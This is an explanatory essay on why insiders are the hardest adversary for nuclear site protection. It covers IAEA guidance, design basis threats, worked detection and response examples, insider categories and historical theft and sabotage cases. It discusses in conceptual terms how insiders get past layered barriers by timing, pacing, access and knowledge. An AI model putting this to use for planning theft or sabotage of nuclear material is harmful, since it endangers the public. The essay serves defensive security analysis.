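# Why insiders are the hardest adversary to design nuclear protection against

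## How nuclear sites are protected, and against whom

Nuclear security is the protection of nuclear material against theft and of nuclear sites against sabotage. Sites rely mainly on two systems. Physical protection uses fences, sensors, locks, searches and guards to keep intruders away from the material and the machinery. Material accounting and control keeps records of how much nuclear material the site holds and where it is. Both systems depend on the people who run them, and the insider threat is the possibility that one of those people will turn against the site.

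Each state is responsible for protecting the nuclear material and sites on its own territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes non-binding guidance on how to do this, which experts from its member states help to write. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material at first covered only material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended it to sabotage and to material and facilities inside a country, but did not enter into force until 8 May 2016, according to the IAEA's guidance on evaluating physical protection. In most countries a national regulator sets the requirements, and the operator, the company or institute that holds the licence, designs the protection and is responsible for it.

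### What there is to steal or damage

In *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018), the IAEA names two primary risks. Someone may remove nuclear material to make a nuclear explosive, or someone may sabotage the material or the plant and cause a harmful release of radioactivity.

The first risk comes mainly from highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium with 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a chemical plant can separate it out. The IAEA classes both as "direct use" materials, whereas uranium below 20 percent would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb.

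The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which is 50 kg of uranium at 50 percent enrichment. Both figures allow for losses in processing, and neither is a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

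The significant quantity is a yardstick for planning inspections, though people often mistake it for the minimum needed for a bomb, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. IAEA inspectors visit often enough that a government could not divert that much material between visits. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kg, while the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it used 4 kg. It is already short of money, so the 8 kg figure is partly a budget decision.

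Inspectors use significant quantities to check on governments. States use a second scale, with three categories, to guard sites against thieves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Appendix M to Part 110* reproduces this scale from IAEA recommendations. The limits below apply to material that has not become highly radioactive in a reactor.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
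|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | more than 500 g, less than 2 kg | more than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 5 kg or more | more than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | more than 15 g, up to 1 kg |

Sites must apply their strictest measures to Category I material, which starts at a quarter of a significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for highly enriched uranium. This follows the IAEA's "graded approach", which matches effort to consequence.

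The amount of nuclear material at a site is a poor guide to the risk from sabotage. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor is low-enriched and would be of little direct use to a bomb maker, but damage to the plant could spread radioactivity over a wide area. To protect against sabotage, the state therefore grades sites by the harm a release could do, and decides how much harm is unacceptable. The operator works out which equipment could lead to a release that harmful if it failed. The parts of the site that hold this equipment, or the radioactive material itself, are called vital areas. Where a theft target and a sabotage target share a room, the stricter rules apply.

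### Detection, delay and response

Physical protection depends on detection, delay and response, which the IAEA defines in its *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021). Detection starts when a sensor, a search or a guard picks up something suspicious, and is complete only when somebody judges the alarm to be genuine. Delay slows the adversary, usually with walls, doors and locks. Response is the arrival of people who can stop the act.

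The order of detection, delay and response matters more than the strength of any one of them. Every barrier gives way eventually, so its purpose is to give the guards time to arrive, and it can do that only once someone knows an attack is under way. Suppose an intruder needs 3 minutes to get through a fence and another 7 to break into a store, and the guards need 5 minutes to arrive. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm at the first touch, the guards arrive with 5 minutes to spare. If the only sensor is inside the store, the alarm sounds after the intruder has broken in, and the guards arrive 5 minutes after the break-in.

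Designers arrange these measures in layers. A typical site has an outer boundary that limits access, a more tightly guarded protected area within it, and inside that an inner area for the most sensitive material or a vital area for equipment that a saboteur might attack. An intruder has to pass each layer in turn, and each gives another chance of detection. If one layer detects 90 percent of intruders and the next detects 80 percent, only 2 percent get past both undetected (0.1 × 0.2). This assumes that the layers fail independently, and more will get through if one fault or one person can disable both.

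Depending on the target, guards may try to keep adversaries from reaching it, stop them before they finish, or keep stolen material from leaving a set boundary. The IAEA calls these strategies denial of access, denial of task and containment. Containment can work against a thief but is no use once a saboteur has done the damage.

To check a design, analysts trace the paths an adversary might take to each target and estimate the chance of detection and the delay along each one, using data from tests of the actual equipment. They also have to run exercises, because a lack of attacks proves little about whether the design works. Visible guards and random patrols may well deter people, but the IAEA cautions operators against treating the absence of attacks as proof of this.

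### Accounting for the material

A guard can see that a door is shut, but not whether the container behind it still holds the material listed on its label. Material accounting and control is meant to check this. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Series No. 25-G* (2015) gives its main task as keeping accurate and timely information on the amount, type and location of a site's nuclear material.

The operator logs each receipt, shipment and movement of nuclear material, with its measured quantity and isotopic composition. Seals make tampering visible, so staff can trust an earlier measurement of a closed container without repeating it. At intervals, staff stop to take a physical inventory, in which they find the material, count or measure it, and compare the results with the records.

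If a site's records start at 100 kg, and it then receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If the staff measure 109.9 kg, the inventory difference, called "material unaccounted for" in older documents, is 0.1 kg. No measurement is exact, so gaps like this also arise at sites where nothing has been stolen, and it takes statistics to tell an error from a theft.

How hard it is to guard against insiders depends on the site. At a reactor, the material comes in individually identified items, such as fuel assemblies, that staff can check one by one. At a plant that converts uranium or makes fuel, it passes through as powder, liquid or scrap, which staff have to weigh and sample.

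Accounting usually detects a theft more slowly than physical protection does. A fence sensor gives an alarm within seconds, while a shortage may not show up until the next inventory. The control half of the system shortens this delay. Staff check that each movement of material is authorized, and the IAEA wants the system to be able to raise its own alarm if material seems to be missing. After a theft, the records also show investigators what is missing and how much, which helps them recover it.

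In this guidance the IAEA treats nuclear material accounting as a defence against insiders in particular. An outsider who breaks in leaves signs of the break-in, but an employee who takes material during ordinary work may leave no trace except in the accounts. The IAEA also recommends that different people run accounting and physical protection, because a malicious insider might work in either department. Accounting staff should need the protection department's agreement to access sensors and locks, and guards should need the accounting department's agreement to access the accounts.

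### The design basis threat

Nobody can protect a site against every conceivable attack, so somebody has to decide how strong an adversary it must be able to defeat. The official description of those adversaries is called the design basis threat. It can cover their number, weapons, explosives, tools, vehicles and computer skills, and whether they have help from inside. It also specifies how many insiders to assume.

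The state is responsible for producing design basis threats, through a process the IAEA describes in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). Intelligence services, police, the armed forces, ministries and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about people who might attack nuclear sites, and discard what is not credible. The authority in charge then uses that assessment to draw up one or more design basis threats, sometimes different ones for different sites. The regulator passes them to the operators, who work out specific attack scenarios for their own buildings and design protection against them.

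Cost also affects which threats a site must be able to defeat. Operators may tell the regulator how a proposed threat would affect their finances and plant safety, and the IAEA accepts that states weigh caution against expense and public opinion. Some threats that the assessment identifies are classed as "beyond the design basis", which means that the site does not have to be able to defeat them alone and the state has to plan for them. A design basis threat is thus a judgement about how much protection to require, based only partly on intelligence. The IAEA warns that a system designed only for currently known threats might fail against future ones, and it asks the authorities to review the design basis threat on a regular cycle or when circumstances change.

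Much of the content of a design basis threat is secret, partly because some of it comes from intelligence sources that governments need to protect. More importantly, anyone who read the full description would know how strong an attack the site was built to defeat, and so what might be enough to succeed. The IAEA publishes a model design basis threat to show the form, but advises states to protect the real ones as sensitive information.

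The threat description can't be kept completely secret, because the people who design the protection have to know what they are designing against. At lower-risk sites, some regulators keep the threat information to themselves and prescribe a fixed list of measures. At the sites where theft or sabotage would matter most, the IAEA sees particular value in the performance-based approach, in which the operator receives the threat description and must show that its system can protect against that threat. Some of the operator's own staff therefore have to know the description.

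### Who counts as an insider

The current definition of an insider is in the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), which revised a 2008 guide. An insider is "an individual with authorized access" to nuclear material, to the facilities and activities connected with it, or to sensitive information about them, "who could commit, or facilitate the commission of criminal or intentional unauthorized acts". An outsider, which the IAEA calls an external adversary, is anyone else who attempts such an act.

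Because the definition includes the word "could", it covers everyone with authorized access whom the site has reason to plan for, nearly all of whom will never do anything wrong. Insider adversaries are the much smaller group who knowingly commit or help a malicious act, and nobody can identify them in advance with any certainty.

An insider may hold any position, from the lowest to the highest, and need not be an employee. Contractors and vendors with occasional authorized access count, as do the regulator's inspectors and first responders such as fire crews. The IAEA also counts people who never enter the site but have authorized remote access to its computers or access to sensitive information about it. Every insider has at least one of three advantages over an outsider: access, authority or knowledge.

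Some adversaries become insiders deliberately, by getting hired or winning a contract. Others start as honest employees and change. Operators screen staff for trustworthiness before hiring and at intervals afterwards, checking identity, work history and references. Screening can't catch everyone, because a motive can develop after the checks, and a blackmailer can force someone with no motive to help.

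So a site has to plan for an adversary who has passed its checks. The timeline of detection, delay and response starts when someone does something unauthorized, such as climbing a fence or forcing a door. An adversary who is already authorized to be there may not need to do either.

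## How access, authority and knowledge defeat barriers built for outsiders

The fences, doors and checkpoints that the operator of a nuclear site builds to stop thieves must also let staff through, so an insider adversary can get through the same way. Access, authority and knowledge each remove a different part of the protection.

### Access, authority and knowledge

Insiders are allowed to enter the areas, handle the equipment and read the information their work requires. This access removes the outer layers of detection and delay. A fence sensor does not sound for someone who comes through the gate with a valid badge, and a door that would delay an intruder for several minutes opens at once. Remote access through a computer network bypasses all the physical layers, and the IAEA advises operators not to permit it for critical systems.

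Most known insiders have needed little more than the access they already had. *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, by Camp and Williams, examines seven insider cases at nuclear and radiological sites, compiled by King's College London and Los Alamos National Laboratory. In most of them, the insider used access that came with the job. One exception was David Dale, who stole uranium oxide from a General Electric plant in North Carolina in 1979. Dale worked the day shift in a laboratory and had no right to enter the uranium store next door, but he came in with the night shift and got into it anyway. His job at the plant still gave him an advantage over any outsider.

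Authority is the power to carry out operations and, for some insiders, to give orders to others. It lets an insider get around the checks that people make on one another. Sites require someone to authorize each movement of nuclear material, and an insider with enough authority can do so. The IAEA gives the example of a manager at headquarters who has little access to the site but could issue a counterfeit order to deliver something to an outside address. Honest staff might then pack the material, sign it out and drive it through the gate, all following procedure. An insider may also pretend to have authority, which works if colleagues are unsure who is allowed to order what.

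Knowledge removes much of the uncertainty that protects a site. An outsider has to guess which measures are in place and how quickly guards will come, but an insider may already know. The IAEA lists the physical protection system, nuclear material accounts, safety systems, operating procedures and response force among the things insiders may know about. Insiders can also easily pass this knowledge to an outsider, because nothing goes missing from the site. The IAEA advises operators to cancel badges and change passwords and access codes when someone leaves, but a former employee still remembers the layout.

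An insider does not need all three advantages. A headquarters manager has authority but very little access, while a cleaner may have access but no authority. Even partial advantages make detection harder to design. A site can watch for outsiders breaking through any one of its protective measures, but an insider may pass several without breaking through any.

Suppose a site has three layers of protection, which detect 90, 80 and 80 percent of intruders. If the layers fail independently, only 0.4 percent of outsiders get past all three undetected (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2). An insider whose badge opens the first two has to get past only the third undetected, which happens 20 percent of the time, or fifty times as often.

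### Choosing the target, the moment and the pace

Unlike outsiders, insiders can wait for a site to become weaker before they act. The IAEA notes that their advantages let them choose the most vulnerable target and the best time, which may be during maintenance or some other abnormal condition, or while staff are moving nuclear material. When a reactor shuts down for refuelling and repairs, for example, contractors arrive in large numbers and normal routines lapse. Two of the seven cases that Camp and Williams examined involved temporary contract workers.

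Evacuations are another such moment, because people have to get out of a burning building quickly and searches would slow them down. An insider might take advantage of a real emergency or create one. The IAEA therefore wants operators to check everyone who leaves a building in an emergency or a drill, both for contamination and for nuclear material, and to include evacuations in the scenarios they test.

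Insiders can also control the pace of an attack. An insider might commit a single act and then wait to see whether anyone notices. If a colleague does, the insider may have an innocent explanation, unlike an outsider who has cut through a fence. Bunn (2023), in *Insider Threats to Nuclear Security*, adds that insiders can plan, collect intelligence and recruit helpers for months while they work at the site. Their organizations are often slow to react to warning signs because they know and trust the person.

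### The same guards, too late

These advantages change the timeline of detection, delay and response. For example, at a site where guards need 8 minutes to arrive after an alarm, an outsider detected at the fence might face barriers that take another 12 minutes to get through. The guards would arrive 4 minutes before the outsider could reach the target.

An insider at the same site has a badge that opens the gate, the building and the outer room, which together accounted for 9 of the 12 minutes. The insider walks through them without causing an alarm and does nothing suspicious until the last barrier, 3 minutes from the goal. The guards still need 8 minutes, so they arrive 5 minutes after the insider has finished.

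Strengthening the outer layers does not help against the insider. If the operator builds a wall that adds 10 minutes, the outsider faces 22 minutes of barriers and the insider still faces 3. To stop the insider, the site would have to get guards to the target in under 3 minutes, detect something more than 5 minutes earlier, or add more than 5 minutes of barriers between the point where the insider's authorization ends and the target.

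Even this example is optimistic, because it assumes that the defenders immediately recognize the alarm as genuine. A stranger in a vault needs little investigation, but a colleague may have a legitimate reason to be there. If a supervisor takes 4 minutes to find out that the insider had no permission, the guards arrive 12 minutes after the first suspicious act and 9 minutes too late. By then the insider may be back at work. The IAEA warns that if staff detect a malicious act but don't identify who did it, they may find it difficult to pick that person out later from all the other insiders.

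### Why a timeline may not apply

The example also assumes that the insider goes to the target in one continuous attempt, which an insider need not do. The IAEA therefore writes, in discussing how to evaluate a site's protection, that the concept of a path or timeline "may or may not be relevant" to insiders.

Path analysis works for outsiders because the building's layout largely determines the order of their acts, and because they have to hurry once someone has seen them. An insider might take one step in March, another in June and the last in September, in an order unrelated to the layout. Between steps, the guards have no ongoing attack to interrupt. A timeline is still useful when an insider tries to do everything in one visit, and it can also apply to the final step of a plan prepared over months.

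For the other cases, the IAEA suggests building scenarios. Analysts pair a target with a type of insider, work out what that person would have to do and where, and list the protective measures the insider would face at each step. They then judge the combined effect of those measures on the whole plan.

An insider who spreads a plan over several steps gives colleagues more chances to notice. If a plan needs four separate acts and colleagues notice and report each one 10 percent of the time, the insider completes all four unreported 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If they report each act 40 percent of the time, that falls to 13 percent. These reports help the site only if somebody follows them up. An odd entry in an access log and a broken seal may each look trivial, and the IAEA advises investigators to examine such signals together.

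### Delay helps only where someone is watching

Barriers are still useful against insiders, especially those close to the target, such as locks and restraints on equipment. A lock that takes 10 minutes to defeat gives the guards 10 minutes to respond, provided that somebody sees the insider start on it. An insider whom nobody notices can use 10 minutes of a quiet shift to defeat it. The IAEA accordingly describes these measures as effective where the area is under continuous surveillance or covered by some other form of detection. It also warns that an insider might use the barrier to delay the guards, which matters most in sabotage, where a short delay may be enough for the insider to succeed.

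Delay can also make detection more likely. A harder barrier may force the insider to bring in special tools, and a search at the entrance might find them. In the worked example, the first suspicious act would then happen at the gate instead of at the last barrier, long before the insider could reach the target.

Physical delay is much less effective at protecting computer systems. An insider with a privileged account could compromise equipment in several rooms at once without entering any of them, and valid credentials let a malicious user in as quickly as an honest one. For these systems, the IAEA advises operators to emphasize prevention and, to a greater extent, detection and response.

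### What the record of thefts shows

According to Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In one of the first well-documented cases, a trusted longtime employee stole highly enriched uranium in 1992 from Luch, a Russian research and production site.

In the remaining thefts, whose circumstances are unknown, someone covertly took bulk material and nobody at the site noticed that it was missing. Bunn and Sagan see "every reason to believe" that insiders were responsible for these too, because an outsider would probably have left signs of a break-in, and there were none. Bunn added in a 2017 analysis of Japanese sites for the Nautilus Institute that nearly all the stolen weapons-usable material that authorities have seized appears to have come from plants that process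 it in bulk. Staff there regularly handle powders and liquids, from which an insider can take a little at a time.

Inferring that an insider was responsible by ruling out other explanations is weaker evidence than a confession or a conviction. A site that fails to notice missing material may have poor fences and sensors as well as poor accounts, so an outsider might have entered and left unseen. An insider is still the more likely culprit, but that judgement relies on the pattern of insider involvement in other cases, so it should not count as further evidence for that pattern.

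By 2023, Bunn had also changed the claim about thefts with known circumstances from "all" to "nearly all", but the claim about sabotage had grown stronger. The 2014 guide attributed "many" of the known incidents to disgruntled insiders, and in 2023 Bunn attributed nearly all of them to insiders.

These statements are based on a small number of cases. Camp and Williams call the collection of seven cases the most thorough account of its kind. Economic hardship after the collapse of the Soviet Union helped trigger three of the seven, so much of the evidence comes from one unusual period. The collection also includes the 2014 sabotage of the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, which it attributes to an insider whom investigators never identified.

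Newer figures do not resolve the question. The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside proper control. According to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), states reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025. The IAEA judged that 3,147 of them, about 68 percent, had no link or no likely link to trafficking or malicious use. Environment Africa Magazine (2026) reports 236 incidents for 2025 from 34 of the 145 participating states, up from 147 in 2024, but attributes the rise to retrospective reporting.

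These totals are a poor guide to the insider threat at guarded sites. Most of the stolen or missing items were radioactive sources from industry or medicine, which can't be used to make a nuclear explosive. More than half of the thefts happened during transport, away from a site's fences and vaults. The IAEA also groups incidents by whether they were connected with trafficking or malicious use, so its categories don't show whether an insider took part.

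### Evidence from other industries

Because there are so few nuclear cases, researchers have turned to crimes outside the nuclear industry. The best-known collection is in *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, for the US Department of Energy. The study combines relevant cases from two older RAND databases with later ones from press reports, journals and interviews with detectives. One database covers 292 anti-nuclear actions in the United States, and the other covers 121 sophisticated or high-value burglaries, robberies and similar crimes.

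This produced 97 incidents. The researchers dropped 22, mainly because the public record was too thin or the crime was unsolved. They then telephoned the organizations' security chiefs and managers to ask how long the insider had worked there, what the motive was, what screening and security were in place and who had started the plan. They dropped another 13 cases because the organizations would not cooperate. They sorted the remaining 62 by whether the insider had worked with outsiders (32 cases), with other insiders (12) or alone (18).

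Across the three groups, insiders used their routine access in 48 of the 62 crimes. Ten of the crimes with outside accomplices took place in front of other employees without arousing suspicion. About 46 percent of the crimes extended over a period of time, and one lone insider went undetected for ten years. The researchers judged only 29 percent of the crimes to be well planned and thought success usually depended on existing security flaws.

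This fits the argument about access and pace, but it carries over to nuclear sites only to a limited extent. None of the organizations had security equivalent to that of a nuclear facility. Some of the targets had no guards, and one crime was the vandalism of fuel at a commercial nuclear plant, although many people cite the collection as evidence about guarded non-nuclear sites. The collection also leaves out organizations that refused to cooperate, most of which were banks and armoured-car companies, which tend to be well guarded. It excludes unsolved crimes too, and with them the insiders who were best at hiding their part. Hoffman and colleagues call the results descriptive and warn against using them for prediction.

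The collection's most important limit is that it contains only insider crimes, so it cannot show what share of crimes insiders commit. Bunn and Sagan nevertheless cite it when they write that insiders commit a large fraction of thefts from heavily guarded non-nuclear sites. International Energy Associates' *Insider adversary study for the Office of Safeguards and Security*, which drew on records from US Department of Energy sites, has the same limit because it included only crimes that insiders had committed with wrongful intent.

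Insiders committed 36 of the 121 major crimes in the older RAND database, or 30 percent, a much lower share than the nuclear record would suggest. But a later study by Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, examined 23 attempted and successful high-value heists. Camp and Williams report in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation* that it found insiders "almost always" had a role in identifying and exploiting weaknesses. The two findings measure different things, since an insider can help with a robbery that others commit. Researchers also chose both sets of crimes because they were interesting, so the crimes may not be typical.

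### Outsiders who have rarely tried

The main objection to relying on the nuclear record is that armed outsiders have rarely attacked well-defended nuclear sites. The number of successful thefts by each kind of adversary depends on how often it tries as well as on its success rate. Suppose insiders make 200 attempts and succeed in 10 percent of them, while outsiders make one attempt with a 50 percent chance of success. There is then a 50 percent chance that the record will contain 20 thefts, all by insiders, even though an outsider's attempt was five times as likely to succeed.

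The threat from outsiders may also be changing faster than the record can show. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, lists five drivers of the threat from terrorists and other non-state groups: growing interest in nuclear terrorism, more sophisticated attacks, support from governments, artificial intelligence, and the spread of nuclear energy. Insiders are not among the five, though Roecker (2025) writes in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* that progress on protecting against them has stagnated.

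Two of Roecker's examples bear on the timeline. In October 2023 Hamas used drones to disable Israeli surveillance towers and communications before its fighters broke through the border fence, so outsiders can also attack detection first. In 2019 Houthi forces used drones and cruise missiles against a Saudi oil plant and disabled half of the country's oil production. Fences and vault doors are little help against an attack from the air. Governments can recognise both insider and outsider threats. *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026) reports that Britain's latest National Risk Register names both insiders and AI-enhanced cyber-attacks as risks to civil nuclear plants.

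One good reply to the objection is that outside attacks may be rare partly because the barriers deter outsiders, while insiders steal in spite of them. The rarity of attacks cannot prove this, because attacks would also be rare if few outsiders wanted to attack. A stronger reply is that the difficulty of designing against insiders does not depend on how many thefts they commit. An operator facing a larger group of armed intruders can add barriers, sensors and guards, and each addition helps to some degree. But much of that spending goes to layers that an insider is entitled to cross. An expert can therefore believe that a state-backed assault would do more damage, or is becoming more likely, and still think that insiders are harder to design against.

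Ranking insider and outsider threats also assumes that they come separately. One of Roecker's own examples is Ethan Melzer, a US soldier now serving a 45-year prison sentence, who joined the army to advance the aims of an extremist group. In 2020 he was about to move to a base in Turkey that reportedly holds American nuclear weapons. To help the group attack his own unit, he told it how many people guarded the base and how they were armed. Attackers with that information could bring enough people to overwhelm the guards, even if the guards arrived on time.

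## Passive, active, violent and nonviolent insiders, and how designs are tested against each

The IAEA sorts insiders by what they are willing to do, because sites need different defences against each type. Ethan Melzer put an entire unit at risk just by passing on information. An employee who switches off an alarm for attackers has to be on site, and one who attacks a guard can no longer expect to go unnoticed. Analysts use the IAEA's categories to describe adversaries in a design basis threat and to write the scenarios for testing a site.

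### Four kinds of insider

One category covers people who help an adversary without knowing it, and the other three cover insider adversaries.

| Category | What the person does | When the person is likely to stop | What can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Helps an adversary unknowingly, for example by clicking a malicious link in an email that seems to come from someone they trust | When someone points out the deception | Training, and limits on what each computer account can reach |
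| Passive | Knowingly gives information to another adversary, but does nothing else | When identification becomes likely | Limits on who knows what, and investigation of leaks |
| Active, nonviolent | Uses stealth or deceit to steal, to sabotage or to help others, for example by ignoring an alarm or opening a door | When identification becomes likely | Surveillance, searches, and records of who did what |
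| Active, violent | Does the same, but is also willing to use force against staff | When guards stop them | Searches for weapons, barriers near the target, and an armed response |

The IAEA notes that the right response to a passive insider depends on when the operator discovers the leak. The operator may notice while the insider is collecting the information or passing it on, or may learn of the leak only at the end of an investigation, when another adversary already has the information.

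### Why identifying a nonviolent insider is enough

Guards usually have to stop an outsider physically, because an outsider in the middle of an attack loses little by being identified. A nonviolent insider depends on a badge, a job and the trust of colleagues, all of which the operator can withdraw once it identifies the person. The IAEA therefore counts a nonviolent insider as "neutralized" once identified, but a violent insider only once the response force stops the attack for good.

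Entry records and cameras that connect an act to a person are especially useful against nonviolent insiders, because the IAEA expects that such an insider might risk detection but would probably not risk identification. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, but not who. Investigators never identified the saboteur of Doel 4, so by the IAEA's definition that person is still not neutralized.

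The operator also has to identify the insider in time. If it learns a saboteur's name a week after the damage, it can prevent another attempt but not the first. The IAEA uses a separate term, "interruption", for a response that arrives before the insider has finished.

A violent insider has no reason to stop when a colleague recognizes them, so the IAEA advises the same response as for an outsider. Guards have less time, though, because the attack may begin inside the outer layers of protection.

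### How the definitions have changed

Most of these categories were already in the IAEA's 2008 guide. That guide defined every insider as an adversary, which excluded unwitting insiders, and the agency added a category for them in 2020. The 2020 version also dropped the distinction between rational and irrational violent insiders. The IAEA had warned in 2008 that violent insiders might use force whether or not it improved their chances of success. The new version is simpler, but analysts lose a reminder that some attackers do not weigh their chances and so cannot be deterred.

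The United States has no equivalent set of categories in its public rules. The federal regulation *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* (eCFR) sets out the design basis threats for US commercial sites, in which an outside attack force may have "active" or "passive" help from inside, or both. Passive help means providing information, as in the IAEA guide. Active help ranges from disabling alarms to joining a violent attack, so the term covers both nonviolent and violent insiders. The rule also lists "an internal threat" separately from the outside attack but does not define it.

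The current wording dates from the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007). The NRC removed the word "individual" from the passage on inside help so that sites had to consider more than one helper. It also declined to treat police, firefighters and National Guard troops as insiders, because they do not work for the operator and are not allowed into the protected area unescorted. It would class an adversary who had infiltrated one of these organizations as an outsider using deception. The IAEA counts first responders as potential insiders, so a corrupt firefighter could appear as an insider in one country's scenarios and an outsider in another's.

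Accounts of the older American threat description differ. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that in the 1990s it consisted of three attackers and one passive insider, who could supply information but not take part. The NRC wrote in 2007 that active help from an insider had long been part of it. Both could be right if the public rule allowed for either kind of insider and the confidential details assumed a passive one, but neither source confirms this.

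### Pairing a target with an insider

When analysts build a scenario around one target, the type of insider they choose can decide the result.

Suppose a site keeps a numbered box in a locked room. A clerk has a key to the room but no permission to remove the box. To steal it, the clerk must enter the room without a scheduled task, pick up the box and carry it out of the building. A supervisor watching the entry log has a 20 percent chance of noticing the visit, a colleague in the room has a 50 percent chance of noticing the theft, and a search at the exit has a 60 percent chance of finding the box.

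If the clerk is nonviolent, the site succeeds when any of these people notices and identifies the clerk. If the three measures work independently, all three fail 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4), so the site succeeds 84 percent of the time.

If the clerk is violent, guards must also arrive before the clerk leaves. Suppose they need 4 minutes, and the walk from the room to the exit takes 5. They have time if the supervisor or the colleague raises the alarm, but not if the alarm comes from the search at the exit. The chance of a timely alarm is 60 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.5). If the guards win nine out of ten confrontations, the site stops the clerk 54 percent of the time.

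A passive clerk does nothing except tell an outsider when the room is empty. None of the three measures can detect this, so the site's chance of catching the clerk is zero.

The same room therefore scores 84, 54 or 0 percent, depending on the type of insider. An improvement may help against only one type. If the operator raises the success rate of the exit search from 60 to 90 percent, the score against the nonviolent clerk rises to 96 percent and the other two do not change.

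In 2008 the IAEA recommended a table of such results, with an entry for each pair of target and insider. Analysts would start with the pairs where protection is weak and the consequences are severe, and check that a remedy for one scenario does not make another worse. Under the current guide, the operator compares its results with criteria that the authorities usually set, and upgrades its measures until they meet the criteria. The IAEA also says that an act with tolerable consequences may still need a remedy if it is very easy to carry out.

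These scores leave out vetting. The 84 percent is the chance of catching a clerk who tries to steal the box, and it doesn't account for how likely a clerk is to try. An operator could therefore improve its screening a great deal without changing any score in the table. The IAEA accepts that the effect of preventive measures is hard to put into numbers, and suggests testing whether the procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them.

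### Where the categories break down

People can move from one category to another, as when an insider who has supplied only information becomes an active one. Rodney Wilkinson, a contractor at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station, stole its blueprints and took them to the African National Congress, the movement then fighting apartheid. Camp and Williams report that the movement encouraged and trained him to sabotage the plant himself, and that he returned to Koeberg in another temporary job to do it.

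The IAEA notes that a nonviolent insider may turn violent. In the worked example, if one in four of the clerks whom the analyst classes as nonviolent would use force when challenged, the site's real chance of success would be about 77 percent (0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 54) instead of 84 percent.

The categories can be read as describing scenarios rather than people. On that reading, it does not matter that a real insider might change from one type to another, provided that the design basis threat includes all the types and analysts test every target against each. A site that had to plan only for a passive insider could meet its requirements and still have no defence against someone like Wilkinson on his second visit.

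The assumption that nonviolent insiders stop when identification becomes likely is weaker still. It fits a thief who wants to keep a job and stay out of prison, but it may not fit someone who acts for a cause or who fears an adversary's threats to their family more than arrest. In the American rule, outside attackers are "willing to kill or be killed", and an insider who shares their cause could be just as committed while working by stealth.

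An insider with an escape plan may also have less to fear from being identified. In 1986, investigators interviewed Glenn Michael Souther, a former US Navy photographer and one of the spies whom Camp and Williams studied, before they had enough evidence to get a confession. The interview only warned him that they were suspicious, and he then defected to the Soviet Union.

Some people do not fit any category. An unwitting insider is someone whom an adversary exploits, so the term leaves out careless or misguided employees whom nobody is exploiting. A careless technician might prop open a door to save time, and a misguided engineer might switch off a sensor in the belief that its false alarms are dangerous. Neither is malicious, but both create gaps that an adversary could use, and their acts may look like preparation for an attack until someone asks about them.

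Colleagues who know and keep quiet are another difficult case. In two of the seven nuclear cases that Camp and Williams examined, people at the site knew about the malicious activity but did not report it, because they were coerced or had found ways to excuse it. At Elektrokhimpribor, a Russian plant where a group of staff diverted isotopes, workers said their colleagues had no other way to make money. These workers knew what was happening, but there is no indication that they passed on information. Their silence still helped the thieves, and a scenario that assumes colleagues will report what they see would overestimate the site's protection.

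### Why realistic tests are hard

The numbers in a scenario are only as reliable as the tests they come from. The NRC has run force-on-force exercises, or simulated attacks on a site, since 1991, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. The NRC explained in 2007 that the mock attackers can analyse the site's protective strategy to choose their tactics. This gives them much of the information a passive insider could provide.

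Active insiders are much harder to imitate. If an employee pretends to attack colleagues who don't know it is a test, armed guards may shoot, and staff may get hurt trying to escape or intervene. If the operator warns everyone, they will be more alert than on an ordinary day. A stealthy mock theft is safer, but managers have to approve it, and anyone who knows the date can tip off the people under test or help them cheat. The IAEA warns that an insider on the response team could use an exercise to disguise a real malicious act.

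Sites also cannot run enough tests to be sure of the results. To show with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 90 percent of insiders who try a certain theft, an operator would need 29 surprise tests in a row without a miss. A site that caught exactly 90 percent would pass all 29 only about 5 percent of the time (0.9^29). Staff would start to expect the tests after the first few, so the later ones would no longer be surprises.

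Operators can test parts of the system more easily. For example, they can check whether searchers find a harmless trial item or whether staff report a missing signature. The IAEA suggests setting up false targets on computer networks and watching who tries to open them, which could reveal a real insider without exposing sensitive data. But these tests don't show whether someone would report a friend of ten years, which a scenario may depend on.

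Regulators also have to decide how much certainty to require. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the NRC proposed changing "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance" in several security rules, including the one on vetting staff for access to power reactors. It argues that the two phrases mean the same in practice and that the rules do not demand zero risk. In the same month, the NRC issued a draft revision of its guide to insider mitigation programmes.

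### Software that looks for unusual behaviour

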